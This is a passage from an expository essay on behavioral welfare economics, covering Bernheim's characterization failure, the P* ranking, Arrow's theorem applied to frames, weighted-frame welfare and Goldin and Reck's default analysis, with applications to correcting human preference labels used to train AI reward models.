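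This form of comparative certification is useful because it can show that one lesson leaves people closer to their interests than another, even if nobody knows how large the losses are or whether the impatience is an error. It is harder to apply when the lesson also changes the standard. The 2018 lesson raised the plain valuations by about 8 cents, although valuing a plain promise of $20 requires no knowledge of compound interest. Ambuehl and colleagues correct for this and still find an improvement, but the correction assumes that the lesson didn't change people's real interest in future money. If it led them to care more about the future, their interests after the lesson may differ from those they had before.

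### How much proof the definition demands

A study of sales tax shows how strict Bernheim's standard is. In 2009 the economists Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft reported that shoppers buy less when the posted price includes the tax than when the store adds it at the register. An item costs the same either way, so where the tax appears is a frame. Chetty and his co-authors treated the purchases made with the tax included in the posted price as correct and judged the others against them.

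This looks like the compound-interest example, with one transparent description and one that requires arithmetic. Bernheim considers the approach legitimate in principle but thinks the researchers asserted the mistake without proving it. They assumed that each shopper has a single, stable set of preferences. If that is true, two conflicting choices can't both be right, and the one made with the less transparent price is probably the mistake. But if shoppers construct their preferences in the store, there may be no mistake. A price tag that shows the tax may remind shoppers that part of their money goes to the government, and some may resent that enough to put the item back.

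The researchers' survey of people leaving the store found that shoppers know about the tax. Their case would have been stronger if the survey had found that shoppers don't. Bernheim allows that shoppers may know about the tax but think of it only when they see it on the price tag, just as the pedestrian knows about British traffic but doesn't think of it at the curb. That would count as characterization failure, but it would need evidence.

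If a study this careful falls short, most attempts to correct a welfare label will too. For example, a developer may find that users rate an answer differently when it includes a warning. To call the ratings without the warning mistaken, the developer also needs evidence that those users had overlooked the risk.

### What the analyst still has to decide

Bernheim's definition avoids the circularity in one important respect, because the analyst can start from facts, such as the contents of a box or the terms of a contract, and discard choices people made without knowing them. But the facts don't settle every question, and some of the remaining questions require a view about what matters to the person.

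Someone has to choose which facts to check. In another of Bernheim's examples, Norma is about to get her physics test result and will pay up to $60 for a security that pays $100 if she has passed. She thinks she has passed 70 percent of her science tests in the past three years, but the real figure is 90 percent. When reminded of this, she will pay up to $80. Bernheim keeps the $80 valuation if further probing turns up no other fact she has misjudged. At a price of $70, her lapse of memory would have cost her $10, because she would have turned down a security worth $80 to her.

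But there may be many other facts to bring up. Norma may have forgotten that she missed two weeks of lectures, or that the teacher marks harshly. Each true reminder could raise or lower her valuation, so whoever picks the reminders has some control over the result. It is sensible to stop when probing finds nothing more, but what probing finds depends on how hard the analyst looked and for which kinds of facts.

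An incomplete correction can also make things worse. Ambuehl and colleagues cite calorie labels. If people overestimate the calories in their food, accurate labels may lead them to eat more, even if they already eat too much for other reasons. The same could happen with the loan. Suppose the user misreads the interest rate and also misses a line in the surveyor's report warning that putting off the repair will cause another $4,000 of damage. Borrowing, the user's original choice, was then cheaper, though the user chose it for the wrong reason. If a developer corrects only the interest rate, the user switches to waiting, and the label is now wrong. Bernheim's second condition rules this out in principle, since it is based on what the person would choose with no characterization failure at all. In practice, a developer may not find every misunderstanding.

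The analyst also has to decide what counts as an outcome. Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, give the example of Norman, who pays an extra $100 in tax that the government uses to help flood victims in Arkansas. Norman thinks most public spending is wasteful, but he would gladly have given $100 to the victims. He never hears about the flood. The tax makes him worse off if only his state of mind matters, but better off if what matters is whether the world is as he wants it to be.

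Bernheim and Taubinsky would leave the decision to Norman, who may care about both, but they acknowledge that asking him is difficult. Finding out whether he would rather live with his false belief requires describing it to him, and then he no longer holds it. The same problem arises for a user who takes comfort in an assistant's exaggerated praise. Telling the user that the praise was exaggerated corrects a misunderstanding but also takes away the comfort, which may have been what the user valued.

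Another open question is how much understanding is enough. Bernheim imagines that Norman would save nothing for retirement if left alone, and 10 percent of his income if he saw advertisements showing happy pensioners on cruise ships. Norman understands little about saving in either case. An expert adviser then explains the consequences of each option without recommending any. Norman chooses to save 8 percent, and says he would choose 10 percent over nothing if those were the only options. Bernheim therefore concludes, without relying on his own opinion about saving, that the advertisements make Norman better off.

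The conclusion follows if Norman understands after talking to the adviser. But understanding comes in degrees. The people who watched the full compound-interest video got 68 percent of the test questions right, compared with 39 percent in the control group, and no fact about interest rates determines what score should count as understanding. A stricter standard leaves fewer choices to learn from, and the strictest would leave none, while a looser standard includes choices that people would reverse if they knew a little more.

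It may be hardest to establish whether new information changed a person's beliefs or only their attention. Suppose a borrower can correctly state that the interest will be $2,680, but decides against the loan after seeing the figure in large red type. Asking about the interest beforehand would have revealed no error. The pedestrian could also have correctly answered a question about British traffic, but he still made a mistake, because he believed the road was clear when he stepped out and it wasn't. The borrower may never have held a false belief, and may only have given the cost more weight when it was in red.

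To tell these cases apart, the analyst needs evidence of what people had in mind when they chose. This is easy to get for the pedestrian, partly because hardly anyone wants to be hit by a bus. It is harder to get for the shopper and the borrower. If the analyst instead assumes that a sensible person would give the cost more weight, the analysis again depends on the analyst's view of their preferences.

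### Sugden's objection

In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, a defense of his 2018 book, Sugden argues that Bernheim still relies on the inner rational agent. To say that someone made an error, Sugden argues, an analyst has to imagine the correct reasoning the person failed to carry out and the preference it would have led to. He accepts that this may be harmless for the boxes, where Norma only has to look inside, but not for compound interest.

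In Sugden's view, a final payment and a rate of return are two ways of describing the same investment. Firms that sell investments use both. The rules of compound interest convert one into the other, and neither description is more correct. In a 2021 contribution to the debate, Bernheim had defended the experiment by saying that it only assumes people care about how much they pay now and how much they get later. Sugden replies that one could just as well say they care about the rate of return.

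This part of the objection is not very convincing, because the 6 percent rate in the offer applies to the initial $10, whatever price Norman pays for the asset. If he pays $15 and receives $24 after 15 days, his money grows by about 3.2 percent a day, a rate he can't work out without knowing about the $24. Bernheim also suggests a practical check. A person offered the asset at 6 percent a day may be willing to pay to find out the final sum, while a person promised $24 may pay nothing to find out the starting amount and the rate. If so, their behavior would show that the first description leaves out something people want to know.

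Sugden's doubts about the comprehension test are harder to answer. In economic theory, a person values the asset by working out what it will pay and then reducing that sum to allow for the wait. Sugden thinks it implausible that people without financial training reason like this. If Norma simply reacts to the words "6 percent a day", she may have no belief about the payment, so the analyst may have nothing to correct. The researchers tested her knowledge of compound interest, not her reasoning about the offer. They inferred from her ignorance that she makes mistakes in everyday decisions, which Sugden calls "rationalistic elitism".

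The study's own results give this objection some support. People who watched the instruction-only video learned about compound interest, but their valuations changed little, so what people can work out in a test may have little to do with how they value an offer. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a particular choice was mistaken.

Bernheim replies that the test is only one way to find characterization failure, and that researchers can also use direct evidence about memory, attention and learning. Asking Norma what the asset will pay would come closer to her actual choice. If she says $19, and changes her valuation when she hears that it is $24, both of Bernheim's conditions hold and the analyst doesn't need a theory of how she reasons. If she says she has no idea, the analyst has to count having no belief about the outcome, as well as having a false one, as characterization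 failure. This stretches the definition a little, but it seems reasonable for someone who is about to pay for the outcome.

Thoma defends Bernheim and Rangel's framework in a different way in *On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics* (2021). As Sugden reports the argument, analysts should treat the corrected preference as the one a person would reach by reasoning well from their current interests. Sugden answers that people's sense of what matters to them may depend on context as much as their choices do. That problem is serious for a choice between two ways of life, but much less so for a choice between two boxes.

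### What the definition can certify

The definition works well for the loan. Before the user chooses, the developer can ask how much they will owe after a year. An answer of $10,200 shows that the user misread the rate. After hearing the real figure, the user switches to answer B and waits. If the user has also understood what happens to the house in the meantime, both conditions hold. The developer can conclude that B is closer to the user's interests than A, without deciding how much this user should care about money.

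Even this certification assumes that an informed judgment is better evidence of the user's interests than an uninformed one, and that B doesn't depend on a misunderstanding nobody has found. The first assumption is hard to dispute when the user adopts the correction as soon as they hear it. The second is more plausible the more carefully the developer has checked.

In the bakery example, suppose the user knew that four in ten such shops close within three years and understood what losing their savings would mean. Their original judgment in favor of A then involves no characterization failure. If the shop closes and they come to favor B, that judgment draws on a new fact and involves no such failure either. Bernheim's definition therefore gives no reason to discard either judgment, and he rejects using regret to choose between them because that would arbitrarily favor the later point of view.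 When informed judgments conflict like this, he keeps them all and ranks one option above another only if people never choose the second when they could have the first.

If the user had remembered the four in ten as one in ten, the bakery case would be much more like the loan case. The answer is less clear if the user knew the odds but had no idea what it is like to start work at four every morning. Bernheim accepts that people can be wrong about how an option will make them feel, and gives long commutes as a possible example. On that view, even choosing a way of life can be an indirect judgment, and therefore open to error. But Bernheim's definition counts an error as a mistake only if it conflicts with information available at the time. The user had never run a bakery but could have asked someone who had, and the definition doesn't specify whether information they could have asked for counts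 as available.

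## Ranking options when choices conflict across frames

Discarding mistakes often leaves judgments that still conflict, as it does for the bakery user. Bernheim then ranks options using the unambiguous choice relation, written P*, from *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2009).

To define it, describe each decision by a menu of available options and a frame. The welfare-relevant domain is the set of decisions the analyst keeps after discarding the mistaken ones. Then:

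x P* y if and only if the domain contains no decision in which x is available and the person chooses y

Suppose Norma always takes an apple if there is one, and takes an orange only if there is nothing else. Between a pear and a banana, her choice depends on the frame. P* then ranks five of the six pairs: the apple above each of the other fruits, and the pear and the banana above the orange. A planner who replaces Norma's orange with any other fruit makes her better off, but the effect of replacing her pear with a banana is ambiguous.

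An ambiguous ranking doesn't mean the two fruits are equally good. If they were, a banana plus one cent would be better than a pear. Under P*, the ranking would probably still be ambiguous with the extra cent, because Norma would still choose the pear in some frames.

The same rule gives ranges for amounts of money. Suppose someone would accept as little as $3 for an object in one frame but no less than $5 in another, and the analyst has no reason to discard either frame. Bernheim concludes that owning the object is worth between $3 and $5 to them. A program that provides the object for $2 makes this person better off, and one that charges them $6 for it makes them worse off. At $4, the analyst can't tell. Discarding a frame can narrow the range but can't widen it.

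### Why P* and no other ranking

An analyst could choose some other rule, such as going with whatever the person chooses in most frames. Bernheim argues for P* by setting out three conditions that a welfare ranking W should meet, where "x W y" means that x is better for the person than y:

1. **Acyclicity.** W contains no loops. For example, it can't put apples above pears, pears above bananas and bananas above apples. Without this condition, a menu might have no best option.
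2. **Respect for unambiguous choice.** If the person never chooses y when x is available, in any decision within the domain, then x W y.
3. **Consistency with the welfare-relevant domain.** If the person chooses y from some menu, and the analyst has kept that decision, then W doesn't rank anything on that menu above y.

The third condition follows because the analyst has already removed every choice they could identify as a mistake before ranking the options. If a ranking put x above y despite a retained choice of y over x, it would imply that this choice was also a mistake, and the analyst should have removed it earlier.

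Bernheim's theorem is that P* meets all three conditions and no other relation does. The second condition requires W to include every ranking in P*. The third rules out any others, because whenever x P* y is false, the person chose y over x in some decision that the analyst kept. So W can only be P*, and the last step is to show that P* has no loops. If it ranked apple above pear, pear above banana, and banana above apple, a person offered all three would still have to choose one. Whichever they chose, P* would rank another of the three above it, which contradicts the definition of P*.

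The last step requires the person to have chosen from all three fruits at once. Developers often collect only pairwise comparisons, and then P* can contain a loop, as when a user marks A over B, B over C and C over A.

The third condition is also the most open to dispute. Bernheim and Rangel describe P* as the most discerning criterion that never overrules choice, so a single retained choice can block a ranking. If Norma takes the pear in 999 frames and the banana in one, P* leaves the two fruits unranked, as it would if she had split her choices evenly. Someone who regards 999 choices out of 1,000 as good evidence that the pear is better for her will reject the condition, and the theorem gives them no reason to accept it.

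### Two labels that disagree

Suppose a user marks answer A as better, and then marks B after a correction. What P* implies depends on which labels the developer keeps:

| Labels kept | Ranking under P* |
|---|---|
| Both | None |
| Raw label only | A above B |
| Corrected label only | B above A |

The developer can rank the options only by discarding one of the labels, which assumes an answer to the original question of whether to discard it. The loan user misread the interest rate, which justifies dropping the raw label, but the developer has no comparable reason to drop either of the bakery labels.

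Benkert and Netzer (2015), in *Informational Requirements of Nudging*, show that the problem is general. They consider an analyst who treats every observed choice as relevant to welfare and wants to know which of two frames leads to better choices. If people choose differently from the same menu under the two frames, P* can't rank the two chosen options, so the analyst can't show that either frame is better. If people always choose the same options under both frames, neither frame is better. An analyst who relies on choices alone therefore can't show that a correction is an improvement if it changes what people choose.

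Asking the user again doesn't help, because each retained choice can remove a ranking from P* but can't add one for a pair the person has already faced. A developer who asked the bakery user again every month would, if anything, end up with fewer rankings. Bernheim accepts that P* may not be very discerning when inconsistencies are common. He considers it honest to admit this and recommends looking for further evidence of mistakes.

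In the earlier example, where a correction reversed 600 of 10,000 labels, P* would support the 9,400 unchanged labels and leave the other 600 pairs unranked. The developer could drop those pairs from the training data. But the assistant will still have to answer users who ask questions like the ones in those pairs, and its answers will then depend on labels from other conversations.

### Options that people never notice

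P* can also give the wrong ranking when a person's choices agree across frames. Suppose a user always reads only the shorter of two answers and marks it as better. P* then ranks the shorter answer first, even if the user would have preferred the longer one after reading it.

Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, make this objection with an example. A supermarket sells four products, t, x, y and z, in two aisles that hold two products each. Products x and y are too big to share an aisle. The store puts y and z in the first aisle whenever it has them, and puts t there only if a space remains after placing everything else. A shopper visits only the first aisle and takes the product they like best there. Their true ranking, from best to worst, is t, x, z, y.

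Whenever the store has y, product x is in the second aisle, so the shopper never takes x. When the store has only x and y, the shopper takes y. P* therefore ranks y above x, although the shopper prefers x.

Masatlioglu and his co-authors can recover the true order of x and y from the same shopper's choices. They assume that removing a product the shopper hasn't noticed doesn't affect which products the shopper notices. If removing a product changes the choice, the shopper must have noticed that product and liked it less than the one they took. The evidence comes in as the shelves empty:

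- With all four products in stock, the shopper takes z.
- After y sells out, the shopper takes x. They must have noticed y earlier and preferred z to it.
- After z sells out as well, the shopper takes t. They must have noticed z and preferred x to it.

So the shopper prefers x to z and z to y, and therefore x to y.

Bernheim can partly answer this objection, because he counts overlooking part of the menu as a characterization failure. An analyst who knew that the shopper skipped the second aisle would discard those choices before applying P*. The objection is still serious for an analyst who doesn't know this. It also means that agreement among the retained choices is good evidence only if the analyst has been thorough in discarding choices like the shopper's.

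The alternative method also assumes that the shopper has a single stable ranking and that the rule about attention is true. Even if both assumptions hold, the method may settle only part of the ranking. Masatlioglu and colleagues describe a person who chooses x from a menu of x, y and z. When offered only two options, the same person chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x. Depending on what the person overlooked, their ranking from best to worst could be z, x, y or x, y, z. Both rankings place x above y, but they differ on where z belongs.

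Choices that agree can still mislead, even when people notice everything. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, imagines someone who always splits a cash prize equally with a partner because keeping all of it would make them feel guilty. They might be happier if somebody else imposed the unequal split, since they would have the money without the guilt. But accepting an offer to have it imposed would also make them feel guilty, so offering it wouldn't reveal this. They choose the equal split whenever both options are available, so P* ranks it first.

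Bernheim uses such cases to argue that economists should define welfare in terms of choice instead of trying to infer a hidden state of well-being. Under that definition, P* contains no error about the prize. But developers collect welfare labels as evidence of what serves people, so they can't certify the labels by defining "what serves people" as whatever the labels favor.

### When a theory of the bias helps

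Benkert and Netzer's main results concern an analyst who knows more than the choices. They assume that each person has a true ranking of the options and that the analyst knows how every frame distorts it. They write this as a function d:

d(true ranking, frame) = the ranking the person appears to act on

They also assume that for every true ranking, at least one frame causes no distortion. The analyst knows d and observes the person's choices in various frames, but doesn't know the true ranking. The aim is to find the frame in which the person makes the fewest mistakes.

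Whether this is possible depends on the details of the bias. In one of their examples, a person looks for a product on a website that lists four options, a, b, c and d, two to a page, some of which may be out of stock. If anything on the first page is available, the person takes the best of those and never opens the second page. The person's true ranking is c, a, b, d.

With a and b on the first page, the person acts as if their ranking were a, b, c, d. The analyst knows how the person searches and so trusts only the comparisons within a page, which show that a is better than b and c is better than d. The analyst then puts a and d on the first page. The person now acts as if their ranking were a, d, c, b, which shows that a is better than d and c is better than b. Both a and c are therefore better than b and d, so the best first page contains a and c. The analyst has found the best frame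 after two observations, without learning whether c is better than a.

In another example, the person goes through a list and takes the first option that is good enough, and the best two options always are. If the list is alphabetical, this person takes a when both a and c are available. If c comes before a, they take c. The order of the list alone determines the choice between a and c, so no amount of observation can show which is better for them, or which order is best.

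Benkert and Netzer prove that sufficient data can identify the best frame only if no other true ranking would have produced the same choices in every frame. They also give a condition under which the analyst can't rule out even a single frame as worse than another:

d(d(R, f₁), f₂) = d(R, f₂) for every ranking R and all frames f₁ and f₂

In words, the second frame removes every effect of the first. The ranking a person acts on in the first frame could be someone else's true ranking. By the condition, these two people would act identically in every frame, so the analyst couldn't tell them apart. But the second person makes no mistakes in the first frame, so that frame might be the best one. The same argument works for every frame, so the analyst can't rule any of them out. The condition holds for a person who takes the first option that is good enough, and for someone who always takes the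 default when choosing between two options.

Even when an analyst can identify the best frame from the data, doing so may require a lot of data. With m options there are m! possible rankings, and for some kinds of bias the analyst must observe the person in m! − 1 frames, which is 23 frames for four options and more than 3.6 million for ten.

Developers rarely know how a frame distorts judgment. Benkert and Netzer give an example with two options, two frames and two theories. On the first theory, people choose the better option in frame 1 and the worse one in frame 2. The second theory reverses the frames. An analyst who knew which theory was true could work out everyone's ranking, but one who considers both possible learns nothing about which option is better. If someone chooses A in frame 1 and B in frame 2, then A is better for them on the first theory and B on the second. Similarly, a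 developer with one raw label and one corrected label can't tell which option is better without evidence beyond the labels that favors one of the theories.

### A case in which the ambiguity was small

Conflicting frames don't always matter much in practice. Bernheim summarizes his 2015 study with Fradkin and Popov on 401(k) plans, the retirement accounts that many American employers offer. Each plan has a default contribution rate, which applies unless an employee asks for a different one. Raising the default from 0 to 3 percent, for example, strongly affects what employees contribute.

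Employees behave as if changing the rate were extremely costly for them. They may be putting it off, not paying attention, or taking the default as a target. Most of these explanations imply that the apparent cost would be very small in some other frame, such as one in which employees commit to a decision a day ahead. Estimates of which default is best therefore seem to depend heavily on which frame the analyst trusts.

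The analysis subtracts the cost of changing the rate only for employees who change it, and their apparent costs are much lower than those of employees who stay with the default. So it makes surprisingly little difference whether the analysis counts those costs in full or almost ignores them.

Suppose that in one frame, 20 of 100 employees change their rate, at an apparent cost of $50 each, while the other 80 behave as if changing it would cost them $2,000. The average apparent cost is $1,610. In the other frame, changing the rate costs everyone $5. The analyst subtracts costs only for the 20 who change, so the total is $1,000 if the first frame is right and $100 if the second is, a difference of only $9 per employee.

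The researchers could reach this conclusion because they had estimates of how much was at stake. A reversed label shows only that the user values A more than B in one frame and less than B in the other. The gap between those relative valuations could be fifty cents or the user's savings. By measuring it, the developer could at least identify which reversed labels deserve further work, probably including the bakery label.

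### Frames as voters

One way to get a ranking without discarding frames is to treat each frame as a voter. *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Naik and Reck, 2024) develops this comparison in detail. If the person chooses consistently within each frame, P* requires unanimity, ranking x above y only if the person does so in every frame. Economists apply a similar standard, Pareto dominance, to policies that affect many people. It can't rank most real policies, because they help some people and harm others, and P* likewise can't rank two options when the person's preference between them changes with the frame.

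Majority rule is the obvious alternative, but it can go round in circles. Suppose a user ranks three answers differently in three frames:

| Frame | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

A beats B in frames 1 and 3, B beats C in frames 1 and 2, and C beats A in frames 2 and 3. Each answer loses to one of the others in two of the three frames. A developer who started with A could switch to C, then to B, then back to A, and a majority of frames would support each switch. A reward model trained equally on all nine pairwise labels would give the three answers the same score, as if the user were indifferent among them, though the user has a clear favorite in every frame.

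The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty goes beyond majority rule. Applied to frames, his theorem concerns any rule that turns the rankings from a finite number of frames into one overall ranking of at least three options, and that meets these conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It always produces a complete and consistent ranking, though it may allow ties.
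- If the person ranks x above y in every frame, x comes above y overall.
- The overall order of x and y depends only on how the person orders x and y in each frame, and not on where any third option stands.

Arrow's theorem implies that every such rule makes one frame a dictator. If the person ranks x above y in that frame, the rule ranks x above y overall, whatever the person chooses in the other frames.

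The analyst may want one frame to act as a dictator, though this would be objectionable in an election, because a normative frame is by definition the one that should settle what is better for the person. The theorem implies that a complete ranking on these terms gives one frame full authority over every comparison. But it doesn't identify which frame is normative, so the analyst needs a reason for choosing that frame.

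P* avoids a dictator by giving up completeness. Another way to avoid one is to drop the last condition and award points, say two for first place in a frame, one for second and none for third. The result then depends on which other options the analyst includes. Suppose the user ranks the answers A, B, C in two frames and B, C, A in a third. A and B tie with four points each. If the developer removes C, which the user ranks below B in all three frames, A beats B by two frames to one.

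Voting across frames also requires knowing how many frames there are, but that number depends on which features of a situation the analyst chooses to vary. A developer who asks for a label once without a risk warning and then once with each of five differently worded warnings has five votes for caution against one. If the developer counts only the raw and corrected labels, the vote is a tie.

### Weighing the frames

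Arrow's conditions take no account of how much better one option is than another. Naik and Reck use that information. They assume that the person has a normative frame and that a planner, meaning whoever has to decide on the person's behalf, doesn't know which frame it is. The planner gives each candidate frame θ a weight ψ(θ), with the weights adding up to 1, and ranks each option x by its weighted average value:

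w(x) = Σ ψ(θ) · u(x, θ)

Here u(x, θ) is the value of x to the person according to their choices in frame θ. Naik and Reck show that a planner has to rank options in this way if the planner's preferences are complete, consistent and continuous, respect unanimity among the frames, and satisfy the independence condition of expected utility theory.

Suppose the user values X $10 more than Y in frame 1, and Y $6 more than X in frame 2. If frame 1 has weight p, the average advantage of X is

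10p − 6(1 − p) = 16p − 6

This is positive when p is more than 6/16, or 0.375. At equal weights, X is ahead by $2.

If a planner can't settle on a single value of p, Naik and Reck suggest using a set of plausible weights and judging each option by its average value under the weights that are worst for it. They adapt this rule from a standard theory of how people decide when they don't know the probabilities. Suppose any p from 0.3 to 0.6 is plausible. The advantage of X over Y then ranges from −$1.20 to $3.60. If the planner measures value relative to Y, X scores −$1.20 in its worst case and Y scores zero, so the rule favors Y.

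But if the planner measures everything from X, the advantage of Y over X lies between −$3.60 and $1.20. X counts as zero, which is better than Y's worst case of −$3.60, so X wins. The two calculations use the same user choices and plausible weights, and differ only in their starting point.

To prevent this, Naik and Reck require a baseline at which the person is equally well off in every frame, and from which any given amount of extra money is worth the same in every frame. Suppose that getting no advice at all is such a baseline for this user, and that the two answers have these values compared with it:

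| Answer | Value in frame 1 | Value in frame 2 | Average at equal weights | Worst average, p from 0.3 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | $30 | $12 | $21 | $17.40 |
| Y | $20 | $18 | $19 | $18.60 |

X still has the higher average when the frames are weighted equally, but Y now has the better worst case because its value depends less on which frame is right. A planner who wants to limit the damage from trusting the wrong frame has a reason to choose Y.

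Naik and Reck apply this reasoning to defaults like those in retirement plans. One policy sets the default at the contribution rate a person would choose if changing it took no effort. Another sets an extreme default that pushes people to choose for themselves. The extreme default can look attractive if reluctance to change the rate is only a bias, but it looks much worse if the effort of changing it is a real burden. The first policy is safer when the planner doesn't know which is true.

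Choices within each frame can't reveal whether the user is equally well off in both frames, or whether a dollar is worth the same in both. If a dollar matters twice as much to the user in frame 2, Y's $6 advantage counts as $12, and frame 1 needs a weight above 12/22, or about 0.55, instead of 0.375, for X to rank higher. Naik and Reck say they haven't solved this problem, which they consider very similar to comparing the welfare of different people. Assuming that welfare and the value of a dollar are the same in both frames is plausible in some cases, because people's choices in each frame agree about the value of money in some situation that can serve as the baseline. In other cases the assumption clearly fails. For example, someone with an addiction may spend any extra money on a substance that, judged from a sober frame, makes them worse off.

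**Choosing the weights.** A weight can stand for the probability that a frame is the normative one, or for a philosophical judgment about how much that view of the person's welfare should count. Naik and Reck describe two ways to get the set of weights that the worst-case rule needs. The planner can select the frames that might be normative and allow any weights on them, which means judging each option by its value in the least favorable of those frames. Or the planner can start from a best guess of the weights and allow for errors up to some limit. Selecting the frames or setting the limit takes much the same judgment as deciding which labels to discard.

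The probability reading also requires a normative frame to exist. If the bakery user constructs a new preference each time someone asks, the probabilities may not refer to anything. Naik and Reck acknowledge this worry, but argue that assuming an unknown normative frame is less vulnerable to it than assuming a known one, and makes it easier to see why analysts disagree. A planner who doubts that a normative frame exists can still treat the weights as judgments about how much each of the user's moods or moments should count, but must then defend those judgments directly.

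Even so, the weighted average can narrow a dispute. Suppose X is opening the bakery, frame 1 is the week in which the user first asked, and frame 2 is a calmer week a month later. If the user values opening the bakery $10,000 more than staying put in the first week and $6,000 less in the second, the threshold is again 0.375. Two analysts who give the first week weights of 0.5 and 0.9 will still agree on the label. This is conditional certification, meaning that the label favoring the bakery is right if the first week deserves a weight of more than 0.375 and a dollar means the same to the user in both weeks.

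A developer who declines to choose weights may still end up using some. Suppose the developer trains a reward model on 7,000 labels from users' first reactions and 3,000 from the same users a month later, without distinguishing between them. The first reactions then get 70 percent of the weight because the developer happened to collect more of them, regardless of which labels better reflect the users' interests.

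## Whether stable answers are unbiased answers

A developer could trust only the judgments that stay the same when the frame changes, instead of weighing frames against one another. If a user marks answer A as better whichever answer appears first, the order can't explain the choice. P* also relies on agreement across frames, but only when the analyst can see how the same person chooses in each frame. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how to learn something about a population even when each person has chosen only once.

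### Counting the people a frame doesn't move

In their main example, an internet company wants to use customers' data to target advertising. Under an opt-in policy, it needs a customer's permission first. Under an opt-out policy, it can use the data unless the customer objects. Suppose 40 percent of customers share their data under opt-in and 65 percent do so under opt-out. To work out how many of them prefer to share, Goldin and Reck make four assumptions:

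- **Frame separability:** which option a person prefers doesn't depend on the frame.
- **Frame exogeneity:** the frame a person faces is unrelated to how they would choose, as when a company assigns defaults at random.
- **The consistency principle:** a person who would choose the same option in both frames prefers that option.
- **Frame monotonicity:** the frame pushes everyone it affects in the same direction. In this example, nobody shares their data only when the default is not to.

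The 40 percent who share under opt-in have gone against the default. By monotonicity, they would also share under opt-out. Similarly, the 35 percent who refuse under opt-out would also refuse under opt-in. Exogeneity means that the customers facing each policy are alike, so the analyst can add the two figures:

consistent choosers = 40% + 35% = 75%

consistent choosers who prefer to share = 40 / 75 ≈ 53%

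The other 25 percent of customers go along with whichever default they face. Anywhere from none to all of them may prefer to share, so between 40 and 65 percent of all customers prefer to share.

These figures describe the population, but the company still can't sort every customer into the right group. A customer who shares under opt-in must be consistent. But of every 60 who don't share, 35 would always refuse and 25 are following the default, and the company can't tell them apart. A developer who shows each user each comparison only once has the same problem with individual labels.

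The first assumption also can't be inferred from the choices, just as Norman's lunch orders couldn't show whether the hour at which he was asked was a frame.

### People who follow the frame

The people whose choices change are often the ones who matter most for a decision. In *Which Way To Nudge?*, Goldin (2015) imagines a sandwich shop that can display either apples or oranges more prominently. Two-thirds of its customers buy the same fruit regardless of the display. Of these, 70 percent prefer apples, compared with only 40 percent of the other customers. Overall, 60 percent prefer apples, but the shop should still display the oranges more prominently, because most of the customers influenced by the display prefer oranges.

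Correcting labels raises the same issue, because the labels that a correction reverses are the ones that didn't stay the same.

An analyst also can't assume that both groups want the same things. People who care strongly about privacy are more likely to bother changing a default, and education or experience may affect both what people want and how easily a frame sways them. Goldin and Reck suggest several ways to account for such differences.

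An analyst can match people on characteristics such as age and income, then assume that consistent and inconsistent choosers with the same characteristics have the same preferences on average. Or the analyst can vary something that affects how susceptible people are to the frame but not what they want, such as the time they have to decide. Goldin and Reck call such a variable a decision quality instrument.

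For example, suppose extra time raises the proportion of consistent customers from 75 to 95 percent, and the proportion who consistently share from 40 to 45 percent. The newly consistent customers make up 20 percent of all customers, and the newly consistent who share make up 5 percent of all customers. So only a quarter of the newly consistent prefer to share, compared with 53 percent of those who were consistent without extra time. Using the original consistent group as a guide to everyone else would have been misleading. This method assumes that the extra time didn't change anyone's preferences, and it doesn't cover the 5 percent who still follow the default.

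Goldin and Reck apply their approach to a large American firm that switched new employees' pension enrollment from opt-in to opt-out in 1998. Under opt-in, 49.1 percent enrolled, compared with 85.9 percent under opt-out. On the four assumptions, 63.2 percent of employees were consistent, and 77.7 percent of those preferred to enroll. What follows about the rest depends on what else the analyst assumes:

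| Further assumption | Default-followers who prefer to enroll | All employees who prefer to enroll |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 49.1–85.9% |
| Preferring to enroll goes with being consistent | 0–77.7% | 49.1–77.7% |
| Employees with the same pay, age, sex and race have the same preferences on average, whether or not they are consistent | 70.9% | 75.0% |
| Among similar employees, only those with enough at stake go against the default | 56.1% | 69.2% |

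The second row has some support in the data, because groups of employees with more consistent choosers also had more who preferred to enroll. In both estimates below it, most default-followers preferred to enroll, but the size of that majority depends heavily on the model.

Employee turnover also provides some outside evidence. Employees kept the employer's pension contributions only if they stayed for two years. According to the estimates, groups in which many people left before then were less likely to prefer enrolling. Goldin and Reck find this reassuring, since it suggests that employees who refused had a sensible reason. But it doesn't rule out bias, because younger and lower-paid employees may be more inclined to overvalue money in hand and may also change jobs more often.

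### A bias that acts in every frame

All of these estimates rely on the consistency principle, which fails if a bias affects people in the same way in every frame the analyst observes. Goldin and Reck illustrate this with a choice between a smaller sum now and a larger one later, where either can be the default.

To put numbers on it, suppose the choice is between $100 today and $110 in a month. This person values money 2 percent less for each month of waiting, and takes off a further 20 percent if it isn't available immediately. The later payment is therefore worth about $86 to them today:

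0.8 × 0.98 × $110 ≈ $86

They take the $100 whichever option is the default, so by the consistency principle they prefer it. But if someone had asked them a year earlier, they would have chosen to wait for the $110, because both payments would have been in the future and the extra 20 percent would have applied to both. If the earlier view is the better guide to their interests, their stable choice is a mistake.

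Collecting more data on defaults wouldn't reveal the mistake, because someone who is right to take the $100 would make the same choices. This person would answer differently if asked a year ahead, but the analyst would still have to decide which answer was biased, and Goldin and Reck allow that an analyst might judge welfare by either the short-term or the long-term view. Some other bias might also affect both answers.

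The privacy figures could be biased in the same way. Of every 100 customers, 40 always share. Suppose 15 of those 40 wrongly believe that the company will never sell their data, and would refuse under either policy if they knew the truth. Then only 25 of the 75 consistent customers, or 33 percent, have an informed preference for sharing. The company would still see 40 percent sharing under opt-in and 65 percent under opt-out, and would still calculate 53 percent. The cautious range of 40 to 65 percent would also be wrong. If the default-followers have the facts right, the correct range is 25 to 50 percent.

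Goldin and Reck acknowledge this limit. They assume that choices reveal preferences until a framing effect shows otherwise, and relax the assumption only as far as the effect requires. This is a reasonable starting point for someone studying defaults. It is less useful to a developer who already suspects that the labels are biased, because it assumes there is no bias wherever there is no visible inconsistency.

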